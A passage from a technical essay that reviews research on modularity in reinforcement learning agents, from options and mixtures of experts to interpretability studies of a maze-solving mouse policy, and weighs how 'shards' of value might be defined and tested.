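SOL's health option looks a lot like a shard, since it seeks one kind of outcome and is most active when that outcome matters. But people wrote its reward, and the hierarchical agent that learned only from the score did no better than the flat agents. Henaff and colleagues also tried learned option rewards, giving one option the task reward and the others DIAYN's reward for being easy to tell apart. They tested this on two smaller NetHack-based tasks, where the agent learned more slowly than with hand-written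 rewards but reached a similar level, well above the flat agent. So nobody had to specify what each option was for, but the agent still needed an explicit reward for making its options different.

### Experts that don't specialize

Engineers can also divide a network internally. A mixture of experts replaces one layer with several smaller networks, called experts, and a learned gating function that sets how much each contributes. Many large language models use this design.

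Obando-Ceron, Sokar and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtures of Experts Unlock Parameter Scaling for Deep RL*, put experts into agents that play Atari games. In these agents, an encoder processes the image, and later layers use its output to estimate action values. The experts replaced the second-to-last layer. They tested the agents on 20 games, with five runs of 200 million steps per game. Going from one expert to eight improved the score of Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, by 20 percent. Making the ordinary layer eight times wider lowered the score by about 40 percent.

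Adding the experts also changed the form of the input, so this result was weaker evidence for dividing a network than it first appeared. The encoder outputs a grid with a list of features at each location. An ordinary agent flattens the grid into one long list, whereas the experts received each location's list separately, as a token.

*Don't flatten, tokenize! Unlocking the key to SoftMoE's efficacy in deep RL* (Sokar, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2024) tested these two changes separately. A single large expert that received tokens performed about as well as several smaller ones. The experts in the original design were partly redundant and had not specialized in different kinds of token. Even a network with no experts improved when it processed tokens and added or averaged the results. According to the paper, mixtures of experts had not brought similar gains to the popular actor-critic methods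 PPO and SAC, which learn a policy alongside their value estimates.

An even simpler change works as well or better. Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, average each feature over all locations before passing it to the next layer, which greatly reduces the number of connections. If the grid has 10 × 10 locations with 32 features each, and the next layer has 500 units, flattening requires 1.6 million weights, while averaging requires 16,000. Sokar and Castro argue that earlier methods, including mixtures of experts, worked mainly because they also simplified the connection between these layers. Averaging improved performance across 60 Atari games without dividing the network.

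Adding modules can therefore improve an agent even if the modules don't divide up the work. The eight options in *When Do Options Help?* had a similar effect, because they compensated for one another's errors.

Experts may be more useful when an agent must control very different systems. *Generalist AI Control* (2026) describes one controller for several machines, including a small quadrotor drone. Reducing the number of experts from three to one raised the drone's average squared error about 67-fold, from 0.059 to 3.98. But the one-expert controller also had fewer parameters, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of having several experts from the benefit of a larger network. In a version with five experts, some had little influence on any of the machines.

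*Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* compares agents with more and less specialized modules on a task where they have to keep track of their position as they move toward a target. When the experimenters changed how the controls worked or pushed the agents off course, agents with less specialized modules had less accurate internal estimates of their position and performed worse than the most modular agent. This is better evidence for specialization than the Atari results, although people still chose the modules.

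### A module for each need

Like the robot with cleaning and charging modules, an animal has to satisfy several needs with one body. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) tested whether an artificial agent with several needs learns better when each need has its own module.

The agent lived in a small grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. It had an internal level for each resource, which started at 0.5, fell by 0.004 per step and had a target of 5. The agent could see only the cells around it and had to learn within a single run of 30,000 steps.

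The flat agent had one network and a single reward that combined all four levels. The modular agent had four networks, each rewarded for bringing one level closer to its target, and chose the action with the highest total value across them. Both agents had about 1.09 million parameters, and each of the four networks received the same input as the flat agent.

Each module's reward was the reduction in the squared distance between its level and the target. Bringing a level from 5 units away to 4 earned 25 − 16 = 9, while bringing it from 2 to 1 earned 4 − 1 = 3. The module with the most urgent need therefore tended to have the most influence on the choice of action, even though the arbiter just added the modules' values together.

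The flat agent's performance depended on how long it explored at random. The modular agent needed almost no random exploration to do at least as well as the best flat agents. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each module's actions serve as exploration for the others. When the agent goes to a new area for food, for example, the thirst module may learn that there is water there.

Halfway through training, the experimenters fixed one of the four levels at 20, far above anything the agents had encountered. The modular agent kept controlling the other three, but the flat agent's control worsened and did not clearly recover. The difference is visible in the averages over 50 runs, although the paper doesn't express it as a single effect size.

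At least part of this difference probably came from the reward formula. The flat agent's reward was the reduction in

D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

where each *d* is one level's distance from its target. If the other three levels are on target, reducing one distance from 2 to 1 lowers D from 4 to 1, which earns a reward of 3. But with one level stuck 15 units above its target, the same improvement lowers D only from about 225.04 to 225.00, and the reward is about 0.03. The flat agent thus lost most of its incentive to look after its other needs. The modular agent's other three rewards did not change. Separate rewards, and not just separate networks, may have protected it.

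Dulberg and colleagues chose a discount factor of 0.5 because it suited the flat agent best, so the comparison was fair in that respect. But the trap that keeps the corridor robot in place appears only at discount factors above 0.5, so their modular agent avoided it. The modular agent might have done worse in a task where it had to plan further ahead.

*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (Dulberg and colleagues, 2023) extended the work. Across a variety of simulated environments, modular agents again explored without much outside encouragement and coped better with change than flat agents did. They also did better as the number of needs grew. The paper suggests these results could help explain why people have long described themselves as having multiple selves.

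Of the designs compared here, this one is the most similar to Pope and Turner's account, since each module favors one kind of outcome and all of them influence every action. But each module learned from its own reward, which protected its values from changes in the other rewards. An ordinary network trained on one combined reward lacks this protection, so these experiments don't show that shards would form in it.

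### From useful designs to trained networks

Even if modular designs can help, training may not discover them. Engineers find good designs by comparing whole agents after training, whereas gradient-based training only adjusts the weights of one network, without comparing it to networks that are organized differently.

Whether a network develops and keeps separate parts may also depend on why they help. In Nachum and colleagues' experiments, hierarchy helped mainly by giving the agent better experience, and a flat agent could then learn from the same experience. Training is unlikely to create separate parts for this kind of benefit, or to preserve them once the agent knows what to do. A network might keep them for longer if they prevent one behavior from disturbing another. Separate networks performed better in the same experiments, which suggests that preventing this interference sometimes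 matters.

Two results bear a little more directly on whether training favors modularity unprompted. SOL's hierarchical competitor had separate options but gained nothing from them when it learned only from the score, and the Atari experts remained partly redundant. In both cases the agent had separate parts, but training on ordinary reward didn't lead it to use them well. This is evidence against the idea that reward generally produces useful specialization. It doesn't rule out shards, because a single expert, or a single option that has taken over a task, could contain several.

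The comparisons provide even less evidence about whether capable agents are modular. Some flat agents did very well, but "flat" describes only what the engineers built, and these agents could have developed separate parts during training. SOL has several options by design, but they all use one network and may share most of its computations. A researcher has to look inside the network to find out how either kind of agent divides its work.

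## Looking for modules in networks trained as one piece

Researchers can study the inside of a trained network in two main ways. They can record its activations, the numbers its units output, and check what these correlate with outside the network. They can also change some activations or weights and watch what the agent does. Several teams have used these methods on networks that nobody had divided into options or modules, the kind in which shards are supposed to form.

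### Three ways to organize a network

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, was puzzled about why behavior should split into shards, and restated the theory as a claim about circuits. In this version, training builds several loosely coupled circuits, each producing behavior that brought reward in the past. A circuit becomes more active the more the current state resembles those that led to reward. The active circuits then compete through the final step that turns scores into action probabilities.

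Millidge described two alternatives. The divisions could be on the perception side, with separate modules that interpret the situation and a common process that picks one action. Or the network could be a single tightly coupled circuit, in which every reward slightly changes everything. An experimenter could try to tell these apart by disabling part of the corridor robot's network:

| Organization | What the robot's network contains | Likely effect of disabling one part |
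|---|---|---|
| Loosely coupled behaviors | One circuit that pushes toward dirt and one that pushes toward the charger | The robot stops cleaning but charges normally |
| Perceptual modules | A dirt detector and a charger detector that feed the same decision process | The robot acts as if there were no dirt |
| One tightly coupled circuit | Units that all handle dirt, chargers and movement | Cleaning and charging both get worse |

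The first two are easy to confuse because the robot leaves the dirt alone in both cases. The difference would appear if the robot also used its knowledge of dirt for something else, such as steering around dirt while carrying clean laundry. Without the dirt detector, it would drive straight through the dirt.

Steering an agent is weaker evidence of modules than disabling one of its behaviors. Suppose the robot's network stores its target as a single number, −1 for the dirt and 1 for the charger. Adding 2 to this number would redirect the robot from the dirt to the charger every time, even though the network has no separate cleaning or charging part to remove.

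Millidge thought the evidence at the time was mixed. In image-recognition networks, detectors for curves feed detectors for fur, which feed detectors for dogs, and all are closely intertwined. Language models seemed to have more independent circuits. Hardly anyone had studied large networks trained by policy gradients.

### A mouse that sometimes ignores the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that moves a simulated mouse through a maze to find cheese. Turner supervised the project. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated mazes. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, and it takes a small image of the maze as input. During training, the mouse got a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which was always in the five-by-five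 block of squares at the top right.

When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right corner instead. The network has no memory, so the mouse couldn't have been following an option it had started earlier. Anything that kept it on course had to be in the current image.

The experimenters examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. A statistical model using three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4 percent of the time, so the mouse's choice depended partly on the maze's layout.

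One of these distances was the straight line from the fork to the cheese. Even after the experimenters accounted for the number of steps, the mouse was more likely to pursue cheese that looked close. If the cheese is two squares away behind a wall but twenty steps away by the path, an agent that responded only to delay would treat it as twenty steps away, but the short straight-line distance also affected this mouse's choice. This fits the idea that a shard's context consists of inputs to the network.

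Turner also argued that pursuing the corner as a goal would not have earned full reward in training. The cheese could be on any free square in the block, so a mouse that only ran to the corner would often have missed it. The network still learned a tendency to go there.

### Channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid laid out like the maze. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels with high values wherever the cheese was. To test what these channels did, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. The mouse's most probable action at the fork changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behavior mainly, but not only, by carrying the cheese's location.

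The experimenters could also redirect the mouse by setting one of the 32,768 activations at that depth, in channel 55, to 5.5. The mouse then often headed for the part of the maze corresponding to that activation. It was harder to redirect to places far from its usual route to the corner.

To measure this, they calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct actions along the direct route to a target, which gives a typical probability per step. In 13 × 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 over all targets when they changed channel 55, and 0.695 when they changed all eleven channels. These figures are not success rates. At 0.695 per step, the mouse would have less than a 3 percent chance of following a ten-step route exactly, although it might still arrive after a detour. Moving the cheese worked better than either change, so other parts of the network must also track it.

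In another experiment, they recorded the activations at the start of a maze with and without cheese. They called the difference the cheese vector and subtracted it from the activations throughout the maze. In 100 mazes, this made the mouse much less likely to turn toward the cheese at the fork. Adding the vector had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner made the mouse more likely to go there, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse less likely to.

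The experimenters could remove much of the cheese-seeking without removing the corner-seeking, but not the reverse. If the two behaviors were fully separable, both should be possible, though the reverse might have worked with a better vector for the corner.

### Whether the team found shards

Turner thought the team had found the shards it was looking for. The mouse had several goals that depended on context, and the goals seemed to consist of smaller pieces that the team could manipulate separately. For example, changing channel 42 had a more local effect than changing channel 55. Turner regarded the circuits that these channels feed as possible subshards.

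One reader objected that channel 55 might only encode where the cheese is, which a mouse that avoided cheese would also need to know. Changing the channel would then alter the mouse's belief about the cheese, not its motivation. Turner replied that any motivation must ultimately consist of simple operations that don't look like motivation. What mattered to Turner was that this part of the network attracted the mouse to a location that normally contained cheese. Another reply was that different channels seemed to trigger cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions.

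The experiments fit the reader's interpretation at least as well as Turner's. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze worked in another if the cheese was in the same place. Adding the vector did nothing, which makes sense because the network had already detected the cheese. If the vector had encoded a motivation that comes in degrees, adding it might have made that motivation stronger. This suggests something closer to Millidge's perceptual modules, although subtracting the vector did not perfectly match hiding the cheese.

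Another reader thought the conflict between cheese and corner was an artifact of where the cheese was placed during training, and a better training method would produce a mouse that nearly always found the cheese. A member of the team replied that even a network trained with cheese in a 15 × 15 block sometimes sent the mouse to the corner.

Pope and Turner define a shard by its reinforcement history, and this mouse was rewarded only for reaching cheese. Seeking the cheese and seeking the corner therefore grew out of the same events, so under this definition they could belong to a single shard, even though the team described a conflict between two.

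*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examined the last convolutional layer of the same network and found channels that each pushed the mouse in a particular direction. High values in channel 73, for example, made it go right. In mazes like those in training, going right then led to the cheese 98 percent of the time. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went right 98 percent of the time, but this led to the cheese in only 33 percent of cases and to the corner in 65 percent.

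So at this depth, the same channel served both goals. The study also set channel 121, which pushes the mouse up, to zero in 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom right corner. The mouse found the cheese in 52 percent of the mazes, up from 40 percent. This is good evidence that one part of the network has a specific effect on behavior. But that part corresponds to a direction of movement, much like the two options that an option-critic agent learned in Seaquest, rather than to something the mouse seeks.

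### An agent with several targets

The University of Cape Town thesis summarized in *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* extended the maze work to a game in which the agent must collect a blue key, then a green one, then a red one to reach a gem. The network had only five convolutional layers and trained for about 800 million steps.

In a maze with no locks, where the agent could go straight to any of the four objects, it still went to the blue key first 93 percent of the time. But most of the network had no separate channels for the four targets. When the experimenters put each object in turn at the end of the same corridor, a channel's activations followed almost the same pattern over time for every object, but at different levels. In one layer, the average correlation between these patterns was 0.956.

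Adding 4.8 to every activation in a later layer made the agent go to the green key first 94 percent of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key 52 percent of the time. The agent could still navigate. This resembles the robot whose target is a single number, because steering works very well even though there is no green-key module to switch on.

Strongly negative activations marked places the agent still had to visit. When the agent collected a key, the activations around that place rose toward zero. When the experimenters set the activations to zero in three arms of a four-armed maze, the agent went to the remaining arm every time. After they shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the altered places, whatever was in them. The effect required only 13 of the layer's 32 channels.

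The first layer was more specialized. Five of its channels each detected blue keys, another five red keys, and three the gem, all with over 90 percent accuracy. Later layers combined this information, and the network identified the next target before the direction to move. In Millidge's terms, it had perceptual modules and a shared process for choosing where to go.

The task may have encouraged this arrangement, because the keys are steps toward the same gem and only one is useful at a time. A robot rewarded separately for cleaning and charging might develop differently. Most of the results also come from a single version of one small network.

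### Moving goals from one network to another

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, from June 2025, looked for goals in a larger agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The agent's network is a transformer with about 5 million parameters and a memory of recent observations. It had trained for a billion steps on rewards for many achievements.

The experimenter first used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a piece of information from a network's activations. The probes could predict what the agent would collect or make next, but probes given only the agent's observations did just as well, so this accuracy wasn't evidence that the network represented a goal. The experimenter also tried to steer the agent using the directions the probes had found, but this failed.

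Changing the weights worked better. The experimenter trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps, rewarding each for just one thing, such as killing cows or making torches, and strongly penalizing changes to the weights. The experimenter then transferred only the weights that had changed most back to the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01 to 1 percent of the total, was enough for the original agent to do as well as the copy on the new reward.

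The weights for hunting zombies also overlapped heavily with those for hunting skeletons, which makes sense because the goals are similar. Repeating the extra training five times with different random environments changed many of the same weights. When the experimenter transferred the sets of weights for two goals together, the agent mostly pursued both.

The study suggests that the extra training may have strengthened existing shards, because the agent seemed to respond immediately to certain conditions without long-term planning. It does not establish whether these weights evaluate actions with respect to a goal.

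This is better evidence for separability than steering alone, because the changes for different goals could mostly be combined. But the penalty favored small changes, so the transferred weights may be a convenient place to adjust computation shared across goals, rather than the part of the original network responsible for hunting cows. A more direct test would be to disable those weights in the original agent and see whether it stopped hunting cows but still did everything else.

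### Goals that survive later training

Shard theory also predicts that an agent's training history will affect what it pursues. Brown and Young (2026) tested this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* without looking inside the networks. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular color and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Most of the agents then trained on a second object. Finally, each agent chose between the objects in 276 pairs, which included colors and shapes it had never encountered.

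The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young modeled each agent's choices by giving every object a score, with the probability of choosing object A over object B depending only on the difference between the two scores. For pairs left out when calculating the scores, the model correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice 89.7 percent of the time.

Features of the first object kept some of their value after training on the second, even if the second object didn't share them. If the two objects shared a feature, that feature became more valuable, while the second object's other feature gained less value than it otherwise would have. For example, an agent trained on a red cross and then a red ring would learn to value rings less than an agent trained on a black cross and then a red ring.

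This is roughly what we would expect if reward strengthens whatever computations already lead to it. A tendency to approach red things gets the agent to the red ring, so it has less need to learn about rings. But a network without separate circuits for red and for crosses could behave the same way, using one shared estimate of how attractive each object is. If anything, the success of a single score per object is evidence against strong dependence on context, at least in this simple task, because it means an object's value changed little with the alternative on offer.

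### Subgoals in networks that predict actions

The clearest link between an undivided network and options comes from *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025). Its networks learned without reward, by predicting what other agents would do next. These agents moved through a grid or controlled a simulated four-legged robot, and had to visit colored squares in a certain order. The training data contained the agents' observations and actions but not their goals.

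Linear probes showed that the networks had learned to represent where an agent is going, which helps predict its next move. In the grid, which had four possible subgoals, probe accuracy rose from 30 percent in the early layers to about 50 percent around the middle of the network. A probe can't always be right, since an agent's first few moves may be consistent with several subgoals.

The next step was to see whether these representations could control behavior. Kobayashi and colleagues kept the network's weights fixed and added a small linear controller for each subgoal, which changes the activations *e* at one layer:

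e ← e + Ue

Each subgoal has its own matrix U, trained on examples labeled with that subgoal. U worked best near the middle of the network. Switching the controllers on in the right order let the network complete longer sequences of subgoals than it had encountered in training, and in new orders. The paper plots high success rates for this but doesn't give the numbers.

They then removed the labels. A second network, the metacontroller, had to learn both the controllers and when to switch between them. It represents the current controller by a short list of numbers, *z*, and updates it at each step:

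zₜ = βₜz̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ)zₜ₋₁

Here z̃ₜ is a newly proposed controller, and βₜ is a switch between 0 and 1. The old controller stays in place if βₜ is 0, and the new one replaces it if βₜ is 1. During this stage, the metacontroller had access to the whole sequence, including later steps.

The switch learned to stay near 0 and jump to nearly 1 when the imitated agent moved on to a new subgoal, although training did not directly reward infrequent switching. It therefore acts as an option's termination function. The base network had no separate component for deciding when to switch.

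The learned controllers also worked outside the situations they came from, but with limited success. Imposing the "go to blue" controller partway through a run raised the robot's rate of reaching the target from 23 to 36 percent. For a transition between two colors that never occurred in training, a controller raised that rate from 10 to 24 percent.

Finally, they used the controllers for reinforcement learning on tasks where the only reward came after the whole sequence. A policy chose among controllers, and each chosen controller stayed active until the switch changed it. This method had a high success rate. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same pretrained network failed, because choosing single actions produced a successful run only about once in a million attempts.

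Holding a controller in place was essential. A version that chose a new controller at every step sometimes succeeded early on but did not improve with training. In the grid experiments in *When Do Options Help?*, by contrast, learned stopping made no measurable difference. The results probably differ because the reward here came only after a long sequence. In a 60-step task with six subgoals, an agent that keeps one controller for each subgoal has to learn from six decisions instead of 60.

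The metacontroller found useful subgoals only when the base network's weights stayed fixed. When the two trained together, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the start, much like an option that runs for the whole task. Learning to predict actions created a useful structure, but training with the metacontroller destroyed it or kept it from forming.

These results are strong evidence that an undivided network can represent extended courses of action, but weaker evidence that it has separable parts. The experimenters added the separate controllers, which all act through the same base network. No experiment removed one subgoal from the base network and left the others intact. The base network also learned without reward, from the behavior of agents that already had subgoals, so its representations aren't shards by Pope and Turner's definition.

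### Options cut out of ordinary policies

In *Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition*, Alikhasi and Lelis (2024) found a way to extract options from networks trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. They used small networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. A ReLU unit calculates a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Each unit is therefore either on or off for any input.

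An experimenter can turn the network into a simpler policy by forcing some units to stay on or off. Each unit can be forced on, forced off or left free to respond, so a network with *d* hidden units contains 3ᵈ of these sub-policies. Twenty units give about 3.5 billion, which is why the experimenters used small networks. They turned each sub-policy into many options by running it for different numbers of steps, and the options could start in any state.

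To pick a useful set of options, they calculated how many steps an agent would need, on average, to reproduce a successful run by choosing at random. Suppose a run has six steps and there are three actions. The chance of reproducing it is 1 in 3⁶, or 1 in 729, so the agent needs an average of 729 attempts of six steps each, or 4,374 steps. Now add an option that can reproduce either half of the run. The agent has four choices but makes only two decisions, so it needs 4² = 16 attempts, or 96 steps. An option that saves no decisions increases the number of steps because it adds a choice. The method keeps adding the option that most reduces the number of steps on a separate set of training tasks, until no option reduces it further.

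The extracted options worked well on new tasks. After learning in small grids with a single wall, agents had to reach a goal in a larger grid of four rooms. In the hardest version, only the agents with extracted options learned an optimal policy. In one run, the options reduced the number of decisions from 39 to 10. Options made from the complete policies were less effective, so the decomposition itself was useful.

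The experiment shows that an ordinary policy contains reusable behavior, but it doesn't show that training had divided the networks into options. The experimenters supplied each option's boundaries and duration. The same procedure would yield sub-policies from any network of this kind, even an untrained one, and the useful ones were found by searching a huge number of candidates. The method also changes how the sub-policies work. In the original network, the current input determines which units are on, so a sub-policy may control the agent for only one step. When used as an option, it keeps its units fixed for a set number of steps, even when the input would normally switch them.

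### Measuring modularity directly

Another approach is to identify the weights a network needs for each of its functions. In 2021, Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained a mask for each function, which keeps some of a trained network's weights and sets the rest to zero. They tested several common kinds of network, but not reinforcement learning agents. The networks often used different weights for the same function when they needed it in two places.

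If agents trained on reward are similar, a child's network might have one set of weights for going to the kitchen to get juice and another for going there to get snacks. This would make shards easier to separate than if every reward strengthened the same circuit for going to the kitchen. But the agent that collected keys reused the same channels for different targets, so the result may not carry over to agents trained on reward.

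*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) looked for modules in reinforcement learning policies. It treated the network as points joined by links and used an extended version of the Louvain algorithm, which searches for groups with more connections inside them than chance would produce. The standard measure of modularity is the fraction of total connection strength that falls within groups, minus the fraction expected by chance. If 80 percent falls within groups and chance would put 50 percent there, the modularity is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. To find out what each module does, the experimenters changed its weights and observed the effect on the agent.

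However, these networks were trained with a penalty on connections between distant units, which encouraged modules to form. The study therefore shows that policies can be modular, but not that reward alone makes them so. The measure could also miss a shard whose subshards are in different parts of the network.

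## Whether a shard can be defined in these terms

Researchers who search a network for shards need to know what counts as one. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher who summarized shard theory in December 2022, urged its proponents to find a working definition of a shard, even a toy one. The engineered designs suggest three candidate definitions: an option that starts by degrees, a module with its own action values, and a behavior layer with a learned priority.

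### A shard as an option

Let *x* stand for the inputs that reach a shard inside the network. Suppose each shard has its own policy and a weight that depends on *x*, the weights add up to 1, and the agent chooses again at every step. The agent's overall policy is then a weighted average:

π(a | x) = w₁(x)π₁(a | x) + w₂(x)π₂(a | x) + …

This gives "context" and "activation" exact meanings. A shard's activation is its weight, and its context is the set of inputs that make the weight high.

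The definition also has a testable implication. An average can't exceed the largest number that goes into it, so under this definition two shards together can't make an action more likely than the shard that favors it more would alone. Any average of the corridor modules' policies would stay less than 2 percent of the time, whereas multiplying the policies raised this to about 79 percent. If a real network rarely stayed when an experimenter disabled either shard, but usually stayed with both intact, its shards would not be options in this sense.

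The definition leaves out bids against an action, because a shard can make an action less likely only by taking weight away from other shards. It also doesn't fit Turner's description of trained agents very well. Turner expects an agent trained on mazes with a red exit in the right half to develop one component that raises the scores of actions leading right, and another that does the same for actions leading to red things. Adding these scores multiplies the components' policies, whereas the definition averages them.

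A single option is also too small to be a whole shard, which may contain many subshards. In *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, Leon Lang pictures the computations that make up a shard as a single tree, which could help with this. Training first strengthens the actions that lead immediately to reward, which form the trunk. It then strengthens actions that lead to states where the trunk actions work, and these form the branches.

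In terms of options, the shard would be the whole tree, and each branch would be an option that ends where the next can start. Skill chaining deliberately builds much the same structure. This definition also includes the link to past reward that the definition of an option omits, but it still doesn't explain how a shard opposes a plan.

### A shard as a set of action values

A shard could instead be defined as a module that assigns a value to every action, with the agent summing these values across modules. A low value counts against an action, so this definition allows a shard to oppose one. It also gives bids a unit, because each value is the module's estimate of return.

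Because the values are predictions of reward, they should change when the reward changes. For example, the charging module's values should fall if charging stops bringing reward. If its estimate starts at 10 and each unrewarded trip moves it a tenth of the way to 0, the estimate will be about 1.2 after 20 trips.

Not every agent would behave this way. Lang points out that some training methods leave the policy unchanged if the reward is always 0. The simplest policy-gradient method, for example, multiplies each update by the return, so a return of 0 produces no update. If a shard's bid kept its full strength through many unrewarded trips while training continued, the bid would not be an estimate of value.

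The maze-solving mouse's preference for cheese that was close in a straight line is some evidence against this definition too, because a correct value would depend only on the length of the path to the cheese. But an inaccurate value estimate could have the same bias.

The definition leaves out reflexes, such as grabbing a pouch, that predict nothing. They could be included by dropping the requirement that the numbers predict anything and letting a shard be whatever contributes to the actions' scores. This looser definition is close to Turner's description of the maze agent, and to a version of shard theory that Lang describes, in which the last layer adds up the shards' contributions. It fits Pope and Turner's account of simple shards best of the definitions considered here, but it is much harder to prove wrong.

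### A shard as a layer with a learned priority

A third possibility is that each shard is a behavior layer like those in Brooks's robots, except that training sets the order of priority. The active layer with the highest priority determines the action, so the outcome of every conflict is exactly specified and the agent needs no high-level policy to resolve it.

A drawback of this definition is that a shard has no influence when it loses. Suppose a robot prefers a room with a charger to a room with dirt or a room that needs patrolling, but prefers a room that both has dirt and needs patrolling to the room with the charger. Neither cleaning nor patrolling outranks charging, so no order of priority explains this choice. An engineer could keep the definition by raising the cleaning layer's priority whenever there was something to patrol, but the layer would then no longer represent cleaning alone.

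Tyrrell's simulated animal had to choose between going east for both food and water and going west for better food. If shards can combine their influence, as Pope and Turner's description of bidding suggests, trained agents should sometimes choose an option that serves two shards over one that better serves only one of them. In that case, it would be wrong to define shards as a ranking of layers.

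### Why almost anything counts as options

Any policy is an option that can start in any state and never stops, and any single action is an option that stops after one step. The corridor robot therefore has one option if we treat its whole policy as an option, and three if we treat Left, Right and Stay as options and its policy as the rule for choosing among them. Both descriptions are correct, but we learn nothing from either about how the robot's network works.

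Adding scores has the same problem. The corridor modules gave Left, Right and Stay total values of 10, 10 and 12. Two modules that each gave 5, 5 and 6 would produce the same totals, as would one module that gave 3, 12 and −1 and another that gave 7, −2 and 13. An observer who knew only the totals couldn't tell which modules the robot had, or whether it had any.

A similar difficulty affects the idea that agents maximize utility. Grace (2021) discusses an objection by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, which starts from the observation that any behavior maximizes some utility function. For example, a creature that just twitches on the ground could have a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact twitch it makes in each situation and 0 to anything else. Knowing that the creature maximizes utility therefore doesn't help us predict what it will do next unless we also restrict what it can want.

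Chan argues that an agent's policy can almost always be divided into fragments, even if the agent rationally pursues a single goal. For Chan, the informative part of shard theory is the further claim that different shards care about different things, such as juice or candy. Lang likewise objects that the word "shard" just names certain sets of computations in a trained agent, and that "definitions do not constitute theorems."

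### What would give the description content

One possible restriction is that dividing an agent's behavior into parts must make its description shorter. Suppose an agent can reach any of 50 goals in the four-room grid, which has 104 cells. Listing an action for every cell and every goal takes 5,200 entries. The eight hallway options take about 25 entries each, or 200 altogether. Each goal then needs a choice of option for each of the three other rooms and the four hallways, and an action for each of the 25 or so cells in its own room. That adds about 32 entries per goal, for a total of about 1,800.

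The trivial descriptions fail this test because calling each policy one endless option, or calling every action an option, still leaves 5,200 entries to write out. The hallway options save space only because the agent's routes to different goals overlap.

However, the requirement of economy applies only to the description of behavior. An agent that worked out every route from a map would also go through the hallways, so the same short description would fit that agent even if it contained no options. The same caution applies to the options that Alikhasi and Lelis extracted from trained networks.

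A definition of shards therefore also needs to restrict the network itself. Each part in the description should correspond to something in the network that an experimenter can disable, and disabling it should have the effect the description predicts. Disabling a charging shard should stop the robot from seeking the charger and leave cleaning almost unchanged. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen weights should not have this effect. Further tests would have to rule out the possibility that the disabled part only detects the charger.

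Even a network that passed these tests might contain parts unrelated to particular kinds of reward, such as parts for moving left and right. To count as shards, the parts must also match the agent's reinforcement history. In the most demanding version of this test, experimenters would predict the parts from the training record before examining the network. If they looked for the parts first, they could probably find some past reward to explain almost any of them.

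### Dense regions instead of a list

These tests assume that an experimenter can tell where one part ends and another begins. Pope rejected this assumption in an early explanation of shard theory, using the example of a three-layer transformer trained with a simple policy-gradient method. People would normally call this one agent with three layers, but they could equally call it three agents that pass messages to one another, or divide the weights into arbitrary groups and call each group an agent. Training would proceed in the same way under each description.

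The choice of boundaries matters once parts of the network specialize. Suppose the network gets rewards for manipulating people, solving math problems and helping people, and each layer can do only one of these. Suppose credit assignment is also perfect, so each reward changes only the layer responsible for it. Rewards for math then never change the layer that helps people, so training doesn't lead that layer to value math. The network's behavior is a compromise among layers with different values.

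Pope doesn't expect real networks to be this tidy, because rewarding behaviors have no sharp boundaries between them and credit assignment is noisy. Pope therefore imagines a continuous distribution of value-related computations inside the network, in which shards are the dense regions.

In an artificial network, part of this idea can be made exact. With the simplest policy-gradient method, the update from each episode is proportional to the return, and the return is a sum of rewards. Each update therefore splits into a part due to cleaning rewards and a part due to charging rewards, and so does the whole of training:

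final weight = initial weight + changes from cleaning rewards + changes from charging rewards

If a weight rises from 0.1 to 0.9, cleaning rewards might account for 0.6 of the increase and charging rewards for 0.2, making cleaning's share 75 percent. This split records how much each kind of reward changed the weight, but it can't be used to calculate what the weight would have been without charging rewards, because every update depends on the updates before it. Many training methods also rescale their updates, which makes the split less clear-cut.

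Suppose an experimenter calculates cleaning's share for ten small circuits and gets 95, 90, 90, 85, 60, 50, 45, 10, 10 and 5 percent. The circuits cluster near 90 percent and near 10 percent, and these two clusters could be called the cleaning and charging shards. But nothing about the network makes any one cutoff correct, and the cleaning shard has four circuits if the cutoff is 70 percent, five if it is 55 and seven if it is 40.

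Turner's view of a shard as a loose collection of subshards also makes it hard to list an agent's shards. A juice shard can be divided into grabbing and planning, and the planning part into smaller computations, so the number of parts depends on how finely someone divides them. One subshard, such as the child's routine for getting to the kitchen, may also belong to several shards. By contrast, the designer of an option-critic agent chooses the number of options, and each option has its own label.

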